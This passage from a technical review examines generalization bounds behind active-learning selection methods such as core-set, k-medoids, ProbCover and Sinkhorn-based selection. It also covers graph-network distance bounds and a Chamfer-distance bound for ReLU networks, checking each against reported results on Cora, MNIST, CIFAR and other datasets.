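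Ma and colleagues later tested FeatProp against their own method, using ten random seeds. On Cora, FeatProp scored 71.0 against 49.7 for random selection with 20 labels, 76.1 against 60.7 with 40, and 79.9 against 71.6 with 80. The gain over random selection is therefore reproducible, but it shrinks as labels are added. There was no gain on Citeseer with 10 labels, where FeatProp scored 27.9 and random selection 28.4. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, the two methods had almost the same accuracy at every budget from 160 to 1,280 labels, although FeatProp had a higher Macro-F1.

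Results for other selection methods are less encouraging. In the benchmark in *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (2024), only one of the established strategies tested consistently beat random selection, and no method based on the network's uncertainty did.

None of this validates the theorem, because Wu and colleagues did not calculate α, λ or the bound for any trained network, so there is no value to compare with the measured error. A selection rule that reduces the mean distance can work for reasons unrelated to the proof. With ten random labels from seven equally common classes, the chance of seeing every class is about one in ten, and a class that the network never predicts contributes an F1 score of zero. Spreading the labels over clusters of similar nodes makes it more likely that every class is included, which would explain why the gain on Cora is largest with few labels.

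They also repeated the comparison with simplified graph convolution (SGC), which removes the ReLUs and applies a single weight matrix to the propagated features. FeatProp again compared well with the other methods, and SGC was only slightly less accurate than the GCN. Since FeatProp works about as well in a network without ReLUs, its success is not evidence for any assumption about how often ReLUs activate.

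### Distance bounds without an activation rate

For SGC, a valid bound follows almost directly from the core-set argument. SGC applies no ReLU between the rounds of mixing, and it feeds each node's propagated features to an ordinary one-layer classifier. If the class probabilities have Lipschitz constant μ in these features and the average loss at each labelled node is zero, the mean-distance version of the core-set theorem applies unchanged.

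Ma and colleagues prove a more general result for networks that do all their mixing first and then apply an ordinary multilayer network to each node. They divide the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves, and require the class probabilities to change slowly only within each community. Let d be the distance from an unlabelled node to the nearest labelled node in its community, and κ the Lipschitz constant of the class scores. Then

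probability of error at the node ≤ Cμd + probability that the margin at the labelled node is at most 2κd

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Each score changes by at most κd between the two nodes, so the difference between two scores changes by at most 2κd. If the labelled node's margin is larger than 2κd, the network predicts the same class at both nodes. With seven classes, μ = 0.1, κ = 5 and d = 0.2, the first term is 0.14 and the margin must be larger than 2.

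This result covers the 0–1 loss and does not need zero training loss. The second term averages over the labels that the labelled node could have had, so label noise stays in the bound, and a learner who has seen only one label per node can't calculate the term.

The proposition does not cover the GCN, which alternates ReLUs with mixing. Ma and colleagues extend it to that case by citing Wu and colleagues' inequality for differences in output, but the three-node path is a counterexample to that inequality. Ma and colleagues' selection method was still more accurate than FeatProp in many of their experiments, including 76.1 against 71.0 on Cora with 20 labels.

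A distance that works for alternating layers has to keep the neighbours' features separate instead of adding them up first. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, use the unrolling tree of a node. The node is the root, its neighbours are the next level, their neighbours the level after that, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. To compare two nodes, they match the trees branch by branch, fill in missing branches with zeros, and add up the distances between matched features. They use the matching with the smallest total.

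For the middle nodes in the path example, the roots match exactly, the neighbours differ by 2 each, and the last level matches again. The distance is therefore 4, whereas the distance based on propagated features was 0. The definition excludes features that are exactly zero, but adding 1 to every feature avoids this without changing the differences. Networks that sum over neighbours are Lipschitz in this distance. The only property of the ReLU that the proof uses is its Lipschitz constant, so the proof doesn't need to assume how often the ReLU is active.

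Vasileiou and colleagues then cover the nodes with N groups of radius ε in this distance. When the m labelled nodes are a random sample from a fixed graph, the gap between the average losses on labelled and unlabelled nodes is at most

2cε + L N (1/√m + 1/√(n − m)) √(2(2N + 1) ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) + a stability term

The constant c depends on the network's Lipschitz constants, and the stability term limits how much swapping one labelled node with one unlabelled node can change the predictions. The bound weakens quickly as the number of groups grows. For Cora with 20 labels, L = 1 and 95% confidence, the middle term is 0.77 if a single group covers the whole graph and 1.75 if there are two. With seven groups, it exceeds 1 however many of the 2,708 nodes have labels.

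They also prove a bound for predicting on new graphs, which requires independence only between nodes from different graphs. Its confidence term grows with the largest number of training nodes taken from any one graph. If all the training nodes come from a single graph, the term is always more than 3L at 95% confidence.

An experiment with 120,000 training nodes is consistent with the direction of this result. On the benchmark PATTERN, the gap between test and training loss was 0.62 when the nodes came from about 1,000 graphs and 0.10 when they came from about 11,000. On a second benchmark, CLUSTER, the gap fell from 1.55 to 0.06, but mainly because the training loss rose from 0.25 to 1.57, while the test loss fell only from 1.80 to 1.51.

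*Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) applies a related tree distance to the classification of whole graphs, such as molecules. Its bound is the sum of three terms: the share of training graphs with a small margin, a term for the size of the network and its weights, and a distance term. The distance term is proportional to the number of classes, the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities and the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph, much like the μCr of the core-set theorem. This bound also contains no activation rate. The Lipschitz constant of a network with T mixing layers contains a factor of 2ᵀ, whereas the true network had a factor of 2⁻ᴷ under Wu and colleagues' assumption.

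On real datasets, accuracy did fall as test graphs became more distant from the training set. The bound was of order 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁶ for earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, but both are vacuous. Maskey and colleagues describe their bounds as qualitative guidelines and stress that the distance must reflect whatever determines the labels. In one test, the label depended on the number of cycles of three and four nodes in a graph. A network that received these counts as features reached 97.9% test accuracy, while a plain network reached 84.9% and the most flexible one 84.5%, although all fitted the training graphs almost perfectly.

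Training on one large graph and predicting on new ones needs a different theory. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, point out that the average loss over the nodes of a graph is not a sum of independent terms, since a single edge can affect many outputs. They assume instead that each node has a hidden variable, drawn independently, and that the probability of an edge depends on the hidden variables of its two ends. Their bound on the excess loss, meaning the loss above the best achievable, has three parts:

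- the difference between the expected loss on graphs of n nodes and its limit for very large graphs;
- the difference between the loss observed on the training graph and its expectation for graphs of that size;
- the loss that remains because the chosen class of networks may not contain the best predictor.

For GCNs on dense graphs, the first two parts shrink as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof is based on how much the outputs can change when one node or edge changes, and uses neither an activation rate nor a distance to labelled nodes. But Keriven and Viegas assume that every node of the training graph has a label, so their theory does not cover training with few labels.

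The bound is also weak for sparse graphs. If the average number of neighbours grows only like ln n, the slowest growth that the GCN result allows, the first two parts shrink like 1/√(ln n). Going from Cora's 2,708 nodes to a million would then reduce them by only about a quarter. Cora's papers have about four neighbours on average, which is below ln n = 7.9, but the condition leaves out constant factors.

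## Largest distance, mean distance and label agreement: what the bounds give on real data

The core-set theorem replaces every distance with the covering radius and bounds label changes with a constant μ that depends on labels the learner does not have. Equilbey removes both simplifications and calculates the resulting bounds for real images.

Each pool point belongs to the cell of its nearest labelled point, and the cell includes that labelled point. A pool point agrees with its cell if it has the same label as the cell's labelled point, and the impurity is the share of pool points that disagree. The impurity is also the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate on the pool, because that rule gives every point in a cell the labelled point's label.

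### The cell bound

Take a pool point at distance d from its nearest labelled point, and compare the network's losses at the two points, each with its own label. If the labels agree, the losses differ by at most λd. If they disagree, both losses still lie between 0 and L, so they differ by at most L. Averaging over the pool gives the cell bound:

|pool loss − cell-weighted training loss| ≤ λ × (mean distance over agreeing points) + L × impurity

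The mean distance over agreeing points is the sum of their distances divided by n, the size of the whole pool. The cell-weighted training loss counts each labelled point once for every member of its cell.

Suppose a pool of ten points has two labelled points, one with a loss of 0.02 and a cell of seven points, the other with a loss of 0.10 and a cell of three. The cell-weighted training loss is 0.044. If one point disagrees with its cell and the distances of the other nine add up to 1, then with λ = 2 and L = 1 the right-hand side is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the pool loss is at most 0.044 + 0.3 = 0.344.

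The cell bound has no failure probability and does not assume independent data, slowly changing class probabilities or zero training loss. But calculating the impurity takes every label in the pool, and anyone who has those labels can calculate the pool loss directly. The cell bound is therefore useful mainly for finding out which part of the distance argument is loose.

### From label agreement back to distance

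Equilbey uses μ again to avoid needing the missing labels. Assume that the label at every labelled point is certain, and let x be an unlabelled point at distance d from its nearest labelled point x′, which has label a. Label a has probability 1 at x′, so at least 1 − μd at x. If x has label a, its loss exceeds the loss at x′ by at most λd. If x has another label, which happens with probability at most μd, its loss is at most L. The expected loss at x is therefore at most the loss at x′ plus (λ + Lμ)d.

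Averaging over the pool and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the missing labels gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

pool loss ≤ cell-weighted training loss + (λ + Lμ) × (mean distance) + L √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The factor C disappears because L is now counted once, for the event that the label changes, instead of once for every class. In the earlier example for the core-set theorem, with ten classes, λ = 2, μ = 0.5, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the distance term falls from 0.7 to 0.25 even if every point is at distance r. If the mean distance is 0.06, the term falls to 0.15. The bound also allows a nonzero training loss.

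This requires assuming that labels are certain, which excludes noisy data. For losses such as 1 − p, this adds no new restriction, because the original proof already needs certain labels at the labelled points. If labels are certain throughout the pool, nothing is random, so the confidence term disappears as well. A point whose label differs from that of its labelled point is then at least 1/μ away from it, so the impurity is at most μ times the mean distance. The cell bound on the pool loss is therefore never larger than the mean-distance bound.

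### How small the distances must be

Let Δ now be the smallest distance between any two pool points with different labels, whether or not the learner has seen those labels. If all labels are certain, μ is again at least 1/Δ. Inserting this into the bounds gives conditions that even a network with λ = 0 has to meet:

- the original bound can be informative only if r < Δ/C, or r < 2Δ/C with the halved class factor;
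- the bound without C, with the radius in place of the mean distance, requires r < Δ;
- the mean-distance bound requires a mean distance below Δ.

When r < Δ, every pool point is less than Δ from a labelled point. Points with different labels are at least Δ apart, so each point's nearest labelled point has the same label, and the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on the pool. The bound can therefore guarantee something about the network only when copying the nearest label would already label the whole pool correctly. The original bound needs a radius C times smaller still. The mean-distance condition is easier to meet, because a few isolated points can keep the radius large while the mean is small.

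These conditions apply to a μ that is valid for every selection. A particular selection may allow a smaller μ, but finding it requires the missing labels.

The greedy k-centre algorithm can be used to estimate how many labels the conditions require. Its radius is at most twice the smallest possible, so if it is still at least 2Δ after k labels, no choice of k points to label has a radius below Δ. If the required radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest points in the pool, the whole pool must be labelled.

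### The bounds on digits and MNIST

Equilbey evaluated these conditions on 1,297 images of digits with 64 pixels each and on 2,000 MNIST images. Both pools have ten classes. Eight distances were available for MNIST. Four of them ignore labels and compare raw pixels, pixels scaled to unit length (the cosine distance), 50 principal components, or 128 random ReLU features. The other four compare the hidden activations of networks trained on 100 to 20,000 other labelled images, with test accuracies from 71% to 95%. The last three columns give the share of the pool, in per cent, that needs labels:

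| Pool and distance | Δ | Closest two points | r < Δ, any selection | r < Δ, greedy k-centre | Mean < Δ, greedy k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.22 | 0.33 | at least 3.3 | 53.9 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, pixels | 3.78 | 1.45 | at least 18.7 | 89.5 | 27.8 |
| MNIST, cosine | 0.46 | 0.21 | at least 8.6 | 88.8 | 20.8 |
| MNIST, principal components | 2.75 | 0.71 | at least 29.3 | 88.5 | 28.9 |
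| MNIST, random features | 1.06 | 0.47 | at least 40.4 | 93.3 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, features from 100 labels | 3.34 | 0.97 | at least 28.5 | 87.8 | 28.1 |
| MNIST, features from 1,000 labels | 8.19 | 2.40 | at least 40.8 | 90.2 | 32.6 |
| MNIST, features from 5,000 labels | 5.71 | 1.72 | at least 29.7 | 87.7 | 27.8 |
| MNIST, features from 20,000 labels | 4.04 | 1.33 | at least 30.1 | 88.0 | 27.7 |

In every row, even 2Δ/C is smaller than the distance between the two closest points, so the original bound can be informative only when the whole pool is labelled. Without the factor C, greedy k-centre must label about nine tenths of MNIST. A better selection might need far fewer labels, since the guaranteed minimum is between 9% and 41% of the pool, but even 9% is more than 148 labels, which is 7.4% of the pool. Better features do not help much, because Δ depends on the two most similar images with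 different labels.

The experiments used up to 148 labels. Each run started with 20 random labels and added 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 more by random selection, greedy k-centre or greedy k-medoids, which repeatedly adds the point that most reduces the mean distance. Equilbey then trained a logistic regression on the labelled points and measured the loss 1 − p, for which L = 1. For such a model, a quarter of the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors is a valid λ. With 148 labels chosen by k-centre, the averages over 50 repetitions on MNIST were:

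| Distance | Pool loss | Cell-weighted training loss | Distance term | Impurity | Cell bound on pool loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.40 | 0.08 | 3.67 | 0.30 | 4.05 |
| Cosine | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| Principal components | 0.35 | 0.11 | 3.49 | 0.26 | 3.86 |
| Random features | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.63 | 0.40 | 2.43 |
| Features from 100 labels | 0.28 | 0.08 | 3.60 | 0.29 | 3.97 |
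| Features from 1,000 labels | 0.19 | 0.01 | 6.20 | 0.21 | 6.42 |
| Features from 5,000 labels | 0.17 | 0.02 | 4.22 | 0.19 | 4.42 |
| Features from 20,000 labels | 0.16 | 0.03 | 3.52 | 0.17 | 3.72 |

The cell bound on the pool loss is the tightest of the bounds, but it was at least 1.40 in all 6,750 runs on the two image pools. The original bound was above 10 in every run. Almost all of the excess comes from the distance term. With learned features, the impurity alone is close to the actual pool loss.

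For raw pixels, λ would have to be about six times smaller for the bound to drop below 1. This may be achievable, because Equilbey's λ holds over the whole input space and the proof uses it only between matched points. The paper does not report the constant for matched points alone.

A third pool has 600 points from two overlapping Gaussian classes, where the best possible classifier is wrong 15% of the time. The right-hand side of the cell bound was below 1 in every run on this pool. With 52 or more labels, the radius was also small enough for the original bound, but the overlap violates that bound's assumption about the labelled points.

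Equilbey also retrained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs after each of five rounds of labelling and measured distances between its hidden activations, which is closer to how Sener and Savarese worked. The cell bound on the pool loss fell below 1 in 195 of 750 runs on digits and in 2 of 750 on MNIST. The mean distance was always at least 1.05Δ, so no bound that doesn't use the pool's labels was informative. The network was small, and larger ones trained by stochastic gradient descent on larger pools may behave differently. However, a larger pool would not make the radius condition easier to meet, because adding points can only lower Δ and, for a given set of labels, can only raise r.

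### Ranking selections by radius

A vacuous bound could still help choose points if selections with a smaller radius also tend to have a smaller gap between pool and training loss. Equilbey tested this by comparing pairs of selections made from the same starting labels with the same budget, and counting how often the selection with the smaller radius had the larger gap, with ties counted as half. A radius unrelated to the gap would misrank about 50% of pairs.

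How well the radius ranked pairs depended on the data and the loss function. It misranked more than half of the pairs at every budget on the Gaussian pool, and tended to misrank them on MNIST pixels too. On digits it did better than chance, and with 148 labels it ordered k-centre and random selection correctly in every repetition. With the retrained network on MNIST, the share of misranked pairs was compatible with 50% throughout. For the 0–1 loss and features learned from 5,000 labels, the radius misranked only 35% to 40% of pairs. All figures come from three selection rules, and the confidence intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

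Minimising the gap between pool loss and training loss is a doubtful aim, because selecting unusual, hard-to-fit points can reduce the gap by raising the training loss, without improving the model. On digits and on the Gaussian pool, k-centre and random selection had nearly equal pool losses, and their gaps differed because their training losses did.

On MNIST with 148 labels, k-centre had a smaller radius than random selection but a larger mean distance, in every repetition and under all eight distances. It labels isolated images and leaves most of the pool farther from a label. K-centre was less accurate than random selection under the four distances that ignore labels, but more accurate with the retrained network at every label budget. On both image pools, k-medoids had lower impurity and lower test error than random selection in every setting. With 148 labels on digits, its error was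 3.1 percentage points lower than random selection's, while k-centre's was 1.3 points lower with fixed features and 2.5 points lower with the retrained network. Where the classes overlapped, k-medoids made little difference.

### Core-set selection compared with random selection

Sener and Savarese had reported much clearer gains. They tested their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Averaged over five random starting sets per experiment, core-set selection was more accurate than random selection and all the other methods, and the margin was largest when the network also learned from unlabelled images. They found k-medoids ineffective and suggested that this was because a random starting set already covers the cluster centres and k-medoids misses the tails of the distribution.

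Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, could not reproduce the advantage of core-set selection. They trained 25 networks per method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from five starting sets with five initialisations each, and found no method significantly different from random selection. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the images labelled, random selection reached 82.6% accuracy and core-set selection 82.4%. They used the greedy algorithm without the integer-programming step, but this is unlikely to explain the different result, because the greedy version also beat every other method in Sener and Savarese's tests.

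Weak training of the random baseline may explain part of the original gain. Munjal and colleagues compared the accuracy of random selection on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Share of images labelled | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported by Sener and Savarese | 60 | 68 | 71 | 74 |
| Munjal and colleagues | 69.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| With stronger regularisation | 79.9 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 |

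The stronger regularisation randomly distorts the training images and averages the weights from several points in training. Its effect is far larger than any difference between selection methods. On CIFAR-100, however, the unregularised baseline was less accurate than Sener and Savarese's with 10% and 20% of the images labelled, and at most about one point more accurate with 30% and 40%, so a weak baseline cannot be the whole explanation.

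Even 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 labels. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, studied much smaller budgets, averaging one to ten new labels per class in each round. Core-set selection and the other established methods matched random selection or did worse. They argue that this happens because a learner with few labels gains most from typical examples and needs unusual ones only later.

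A simple model from their paper shows when a hard label becomes more useful than an easy one. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, and that the error is exp(−k) on the easy inputs after k easy labels and exp(−k/10) on the hard inputs after k hard labels. After m random labels, another easy label lowers the total error at a rate of 0.8 exp(−0.8m), and another hard label lowers it at a rate of 0.02 exp(−0.02m). The easy label lowers the error more until m reaches about 4.7, and the hard label does after that.

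TypiClust divides the pool into clusters and labels the point in the densest part of each. With ten labels on CIFAR-10 and a training method that also uses the unlabelled images, it reached 93.2% accuracy, improving on random selection by 39.4%.

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) compared core-set selection with random selection at several budgets on CIFAR-10. Core-set selection did better than random when 5,000 labels were added to 5,000, the setting Sener and Savarese had used, but not when 1,000 were added to 1,000. A dependence on budget would explain both the original gains and the failures at small budgets, although Munjal and colleagues found no gain at large budgets either. It also fits the opposite results for k-medoids, which failed with thousands of labels and worked with 148.

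### Replacing the radius

Yehuda and colleagues drop the requirement to cover every point. They fix a distance t and define the coverage as the probability that a new point lies within t of a labelled one. The purity is the probability that all points within t of a new point share its label. If every input has one true label, then

nearest-neighbour error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

A misclassified point is either uncovered or has a labelled point with a different label within t, in which case its surroundings are not pure. The error is therefore at most the uncovered fraction plus the impure fraction. Suppose a small t gives coverage 0.8 and purity 0.95, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If covering every point requires a larger t with purity 0.3, the bound rises to 0.70. With few labels, leaving outliers uncovered is therefore better.

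The ProbCover method repeatedly labels the point that covers the most uncovered points, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. To choose t, it needs the purity, which depends on the missing labels. ProbCover uses clusters in place of those labels, so the resulting value is an estimate rather than a guarantee. The bound applies only to the nearest-neighbour rule, but the method also worked well for neural networks, provided it measured distances between learned features rather than raw pixels.

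Another replacement is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Mahmood, Fidler and Law proposed choosing the labelled set with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the pool, weighting every labelled point equally. According to Equilbey, their bound limits the difference between the pool loss and the ordinary training loss.

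The equal weights make the Wasserstein distance at least as large as the mean distance. Suppose eight pool points are at position 0 and two at position 10, with one label at each position. The mean distance is zero. Equal weights put probability 0.5 at each position, while the pool has 0.8 and 0.2, so a probability of 0.3 must move a distance of 10 and the Wasserstein distance is 3. The larger value is justified if the training loss is not zero. For example, if the loss is 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 10, the training loss is 0.5 and the pool loss is 0.2, so they differ even though the mean distance is zero.

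Menden, Saleh and Iske (2024), in *Bounds on the Generalization Error in Active Learning*, bound the expected loss on new data by the sum of the training loss, the Wasserstein distance, a Rademacher complexity and a confidence term. For ReLU networks, they require the product of the layers' spectral norms to be at most 1. This is demanding. Zero hinge loss requires scores of at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, so such a network can achieve it only if labelled points of opposite classes are at least 2 apart.

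The proof also treats the label probabilities as the same at every input, without justification, so the bound has no counterpart to μ. Suppose the label changes from A to B at position 0, the training points are at −0.001 and the new points are at 0.001. A classifier that always answers A has training loss 0 and expected 0–1 loss 1, but the Wasserstein distance between the training and new points is only 0.002. If this is the only classifier in the class, the Rademacher complexity is zero, and with enough training points the bound falls far below the true loss.

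Minimising the Wasserstein distance exactly is also slow. In *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport*, Hajal, Besançon and Malick (2026) stopped the integer program of Mahmood and colleagues after three hours because it had not found a competitive solution. They instead use the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance with a correction that makes it zero for identical distributions. Its gradient takes little computation and indicates which labelled point to exchange for which unlabelled one.

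Their bound on the gap between pool loss and training loss is

λ √(Sinkhorn divergence + variance of the labelled points + variance of the pool)

The variances do not go to zero as the number of labels grows. If every pool point had a label, the gap and the divergence would both be zero, but the bound would still be λ times the square root of twice the pool's variance. The theorem gives the method limited support because it uses squared distances, while the experiments use unsquared ones.

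The experiments themselves are more convincing. They include two sets of brain recordings, in which a linear classifier on features learned without labels has to tell left-hand from right-hand movements. The mean accuracies over ten repetitions, in per cent, were:

| Selection | First set, 2 labels | First set, 10 labels | Second set, 2 labels | Second set, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn divergence | 80.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
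| k-medoids | 58.8 | 76.5 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| Random | 53.5 | 74.4 | 52.9 | 77.2 |
| k-centre | 50.0 | 62.9 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

K-centre was worse than random selection at all five budgets from 2 to 10 labels on both sets, while k-medoids beat random selection in eight of the ten comparisons. The Sinkhorn method's accuracy on the first set fell to 71.4% with four labels and then recovered with more, so a smaller divergence from the pool does not guarantee a better classifier at every budget.

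Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, replace the radius with a clustering cost, the sum of squared distances to the nearest cluster centre. They use a fifth of the label budget on points near the centres and measure the current model's loss there. They estimate every other point's loss as the loss at its centre plus a constant times its squared distance from the centre. They then sample the remaining points with probabilities proportional to these estimates, so points are more likely to be labelled if they are far from their centre or if the loss at their centre is high. Weighting each sampled point by the inverse of its probability corrects for the uneven sampling.

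The clustering guarantee does not need zero training loss. But as Equilbey points out, it concerns the loss of the model that guided the sampling, which the user will discard after retraining on the new labels.

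## A distance bound evaluated on networks trained with 20 to 200 images

With fixed features, every distance bound that Equilbey calculated on real images was vacuous. But in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) constructed a network from 20 to 200 MNIST training images, and their bound exceeded its measured test loss by only 22% on average. For networks trained in the usual way from random weights, the bound was about 35 times the test loss.

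### The bound and its proof

The loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the network's output and a label vector, which usually has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The network has no softmax, so its training loss can be exactly zero.

Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of everything after it, or 1 if that is larger. If the training loss is zero, then

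test loss ≤ K² × average of (‖W(x − x′)‖ + ‖y − y′‖)²

The average is over the test points x with labels y. For each test point, x′ is the training point, with label y′, that minimises the bracketed expression. The square root of this average is the one-directional Chamfer distance from the test set to the training set.

Suppose that, after the first layer, the training image nearest to a test image is 0.2 away but shows a different digit, and the nearest image of the same digit is 1.0 away. Two different label vectors are √2 apart, so the brackets are 0.2 + √2 ≈ 1.61 and 1.0 + 0 = 1.0, and the bound uses the smaller one, from the image of the same digit. The distance is measured only from test points to training points, because there must be a training point near every test point but not a test point near every training point. If the only test point is at 0 and the training points are at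 0 and 10, all with the same label, the distance from the test set to the training set is zero, while the distance in the other direction is 7.07.

The proof takes a few lines. Since the network f fits the training point exactly, f(x′) = y′, and the error at the test point splits into two parts:

f(x) − y = (f(x) − f(x′)) + (y′ − y)

The first part has length at most K‖W(x − x′)‖, because the first layer's biases cancel. The second has length at most K‖y − y′‖, because K is at least 1. Squaring the sum, choosing the best training point and averaging over the test set gives the bound. The argument involves no randomness, so the training and test points may come from different distributions. Bapu and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell apples from oranges in one country and is tested on fruit from another.

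If the training loss is not zero, the error at x′ adds a third part. Let d be the Chamfer distance and R the average squared error at the paired training points, counting a training point once for every test point paired with it. For any s > 0,

test loss ≤ (1 + s)K²d² + (1 + 1/s)R

The best choice of s turns the right-hand side into (Kd + √R)². With Kd = 0.9, the bound is 0.81 when R = 0 and 1.0 when R = 0.01, so a small training error can raise the bound by much more than its own size.

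Bapu and colleagues also prove a cruder bound on the gap between test and training loss. It uses the diameter of the whole dataset instead of pairing points. With the constant from their proof and the usual label vectors, the bound is above 22 whenever the data contain at least two classes.

### A network that fits the training images by construction

The training inputs must be linearly independent, so the number of training points, m, cannot exceed the number of input dimensions. Some linear map then fits all the labels exactly. If m is smaller than the number of dimensions, many linear maps fit them, and the minimum-norm interpolant is the one whose matrix has the smallest Frobenius norm.

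The constructed network applies this map in its first layer and fills the rest of the layer with zeros. The ReLU leaves the outputs for the training points unchanged because the label vectors have no negative entries. (For labels with negative entries, the construction adds a constant to every label and subtracts it in the last layer.) Each later layer copies the numbers it receives. The network therefore computes the ReLU of the minimum-norm linear interpolant, and it is built without gradient descent. The construction follows Chen and Moore (2025), *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*.

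For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) with label (1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with label (0, 1). The minimum-norm interpolant returns the first two coordinates. A test point (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) of the first class gives (0.8, −0.3) before the ReLU and (0.8, 0) after it, so the network's loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The bound is the squared distance before the ReLU from the test point to the nearest training point, (1, 0), which is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13.

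Copying has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so K = 1 for any number of layers, provided the widths never increase from one layer to the next and never fall below C. This is the architecture independence in the paper's title, and it holds for one particular solution, in which the extra layers only copy their input.

The first layer can still be steep. If the input (1, 0) has target 1 and the input (1, 0.1) has target 0, the only linear map that fits both has weights 1 and −10. The bound includes this slope through W, so nearly parallel training inputs with different labels can make the bound large.

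The third coordinate of the test point had no effect in the example because it was zero in both training inputs. In general, the constructed network's output does not depend on any part of an image that is perpendicular to all the training images. Bapu and colleagues regard this as a key reason for the absence of overfitting. They state it for every network with zero training loss, but it does not hold for all of them. With a single training input (1, 0) and target 1, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both fit perfectly, but with (1, 5) the output also depends strongly on the unused coordinate. In their proof, Bapu and colleagues choose the minimum-norm solution without stating that there are others.

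Ordinary training does not produce it either. Each gradient step changes the first layer's weights only along the training inputs, so the layer keeps its random initial response to directions orthogonal to those inputs. With 20 training images of 784 pixels each, these directions span at least 764 of the 784 dimensions.

### The measurements on MNIST

Bapu and colleagues added experiments in a revision of January 2026. The networks had 784 inputs, 784 hidden ReLUs, ten outputs and no biases. The training images were a random selection that had to include all ten digits, and the same 20 test images served throughout. Bapu and colleagues compared the constructed network with two kinds of trained network, one that started from the constructed weights and one that started from random weights. Training consisted of 70 epochs of stochastic gradient descent. For training sets of 20 to 200 images,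 the ratio of the bound to the test loss was:

| Network | Smallest | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| Trained from the constructed weights | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| Trained from random weights | 29.21 | 34.51 | 48.09 |

The second row adds little. Bapu and colleagues included it to show that the constructed network is stable under gradient descent, but at zero training loss every gradient is zero, so the weights do not move. A test of stability would have to start from slightly different weights.

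The constructed network had a lower test loss than the average randomly initialised one when the training set was very small. With more images, the randomly initialised networks did better, despite their far larger bounds.

Many pixels show the same background in every MNIST image, so the images span only about 550 dimensions, and the experiments therefore stopped at 550 training images. The bound for the constructed network worsened above 200 images. Bapu and colleagues infer that most of the variation in MNIST lies in at most about 200 dimensions, and they recommend no more than 20 training images per digit. This explanation fits the construction, because once the training images cover the main directions of variation, a new image is nearly a combination of earlier ones, and fitting its label exactly requires large weights.

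They also point out that the constructed network's bound is an upper limit on the smallest test loss that any weights can achieve. This is of little use, because that smallest loss is normally zero. The same construction can fit all the training and test images at once, as long as they are linearly independent.

### Why the bound is loose after random initialisation

For a network with several layers after the first, Bapu and colleagues replace K with the product of those layers' spectral norms, or with 1 if that product is less than 1. The product is exactly 1 for the constructed network. They attribute the ratio of 34.5 for randomly initialised networks to this product, which they consider a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

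Such products are far too large for deep networks, but the networks in the table have only one layer after the first, so the product has a single factor, the spectral norm of the second weight matrix. When all the hidden ReLUs are active, the rest of the network is just that matrix, so the norm is its exact Lipschitz constant and a better estimate could not lower the bound.

The looseness must come from applying a worst-case constant to a typical difference between images. The second layer turns 784 numbers into ten, so changes along at least 774 directions in the hidden layer have no effect on its output, but the Chamfer distance includes changes in all directions. Suppose the second layer's weights still have their standard random initialisation, with variance 2/784. A hidden-layer difference of length 1 can then change the output by a squared length of at most about 2.5, the squared spectral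 norm. For a difference in a random direction, the average is only 0.026, about 97 times less. Training changes these weights, so the calculation shows only that a ratio of this size can occur without unusual norms. In the constructed network, the first layer already reduces each image to ten numbers, and the distance includes nothing that later layers discard.

The bound for randomly initialised networks rose with depth, though less for the smallest training sets. Some of the deeper networks did not reach a training loss below 0.001, which is consistent with Chen and Moore's result that depth can make gradient descent less efficient.

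### What the ratio of 1.22 measures

The close match for the constructed network has a simple explanation. After the first layer, every training image lies exactly at its own label vector, so Wx′ = y′ and the bracket in the bound becomes

‖Wx − y′‖ + ‖y′ − y‖

By the triangle inequality, the bound is never less than ‖Wx − y‖, and it equals ‖Wx − y‖ if some training image has the same label as the test image, which the experiments guaranteed by including all ten digits. With the usual label vectors, the bound is therefore the test loss of the linear interpolant, and the network's test loss is the same quantity after the ReLU has set negative scores to zero. The ratio of 1.22 means that these negative scores account for roughly 18% of the linear model's loss, and it is not evidence that distances between images predict how well a network generalises.

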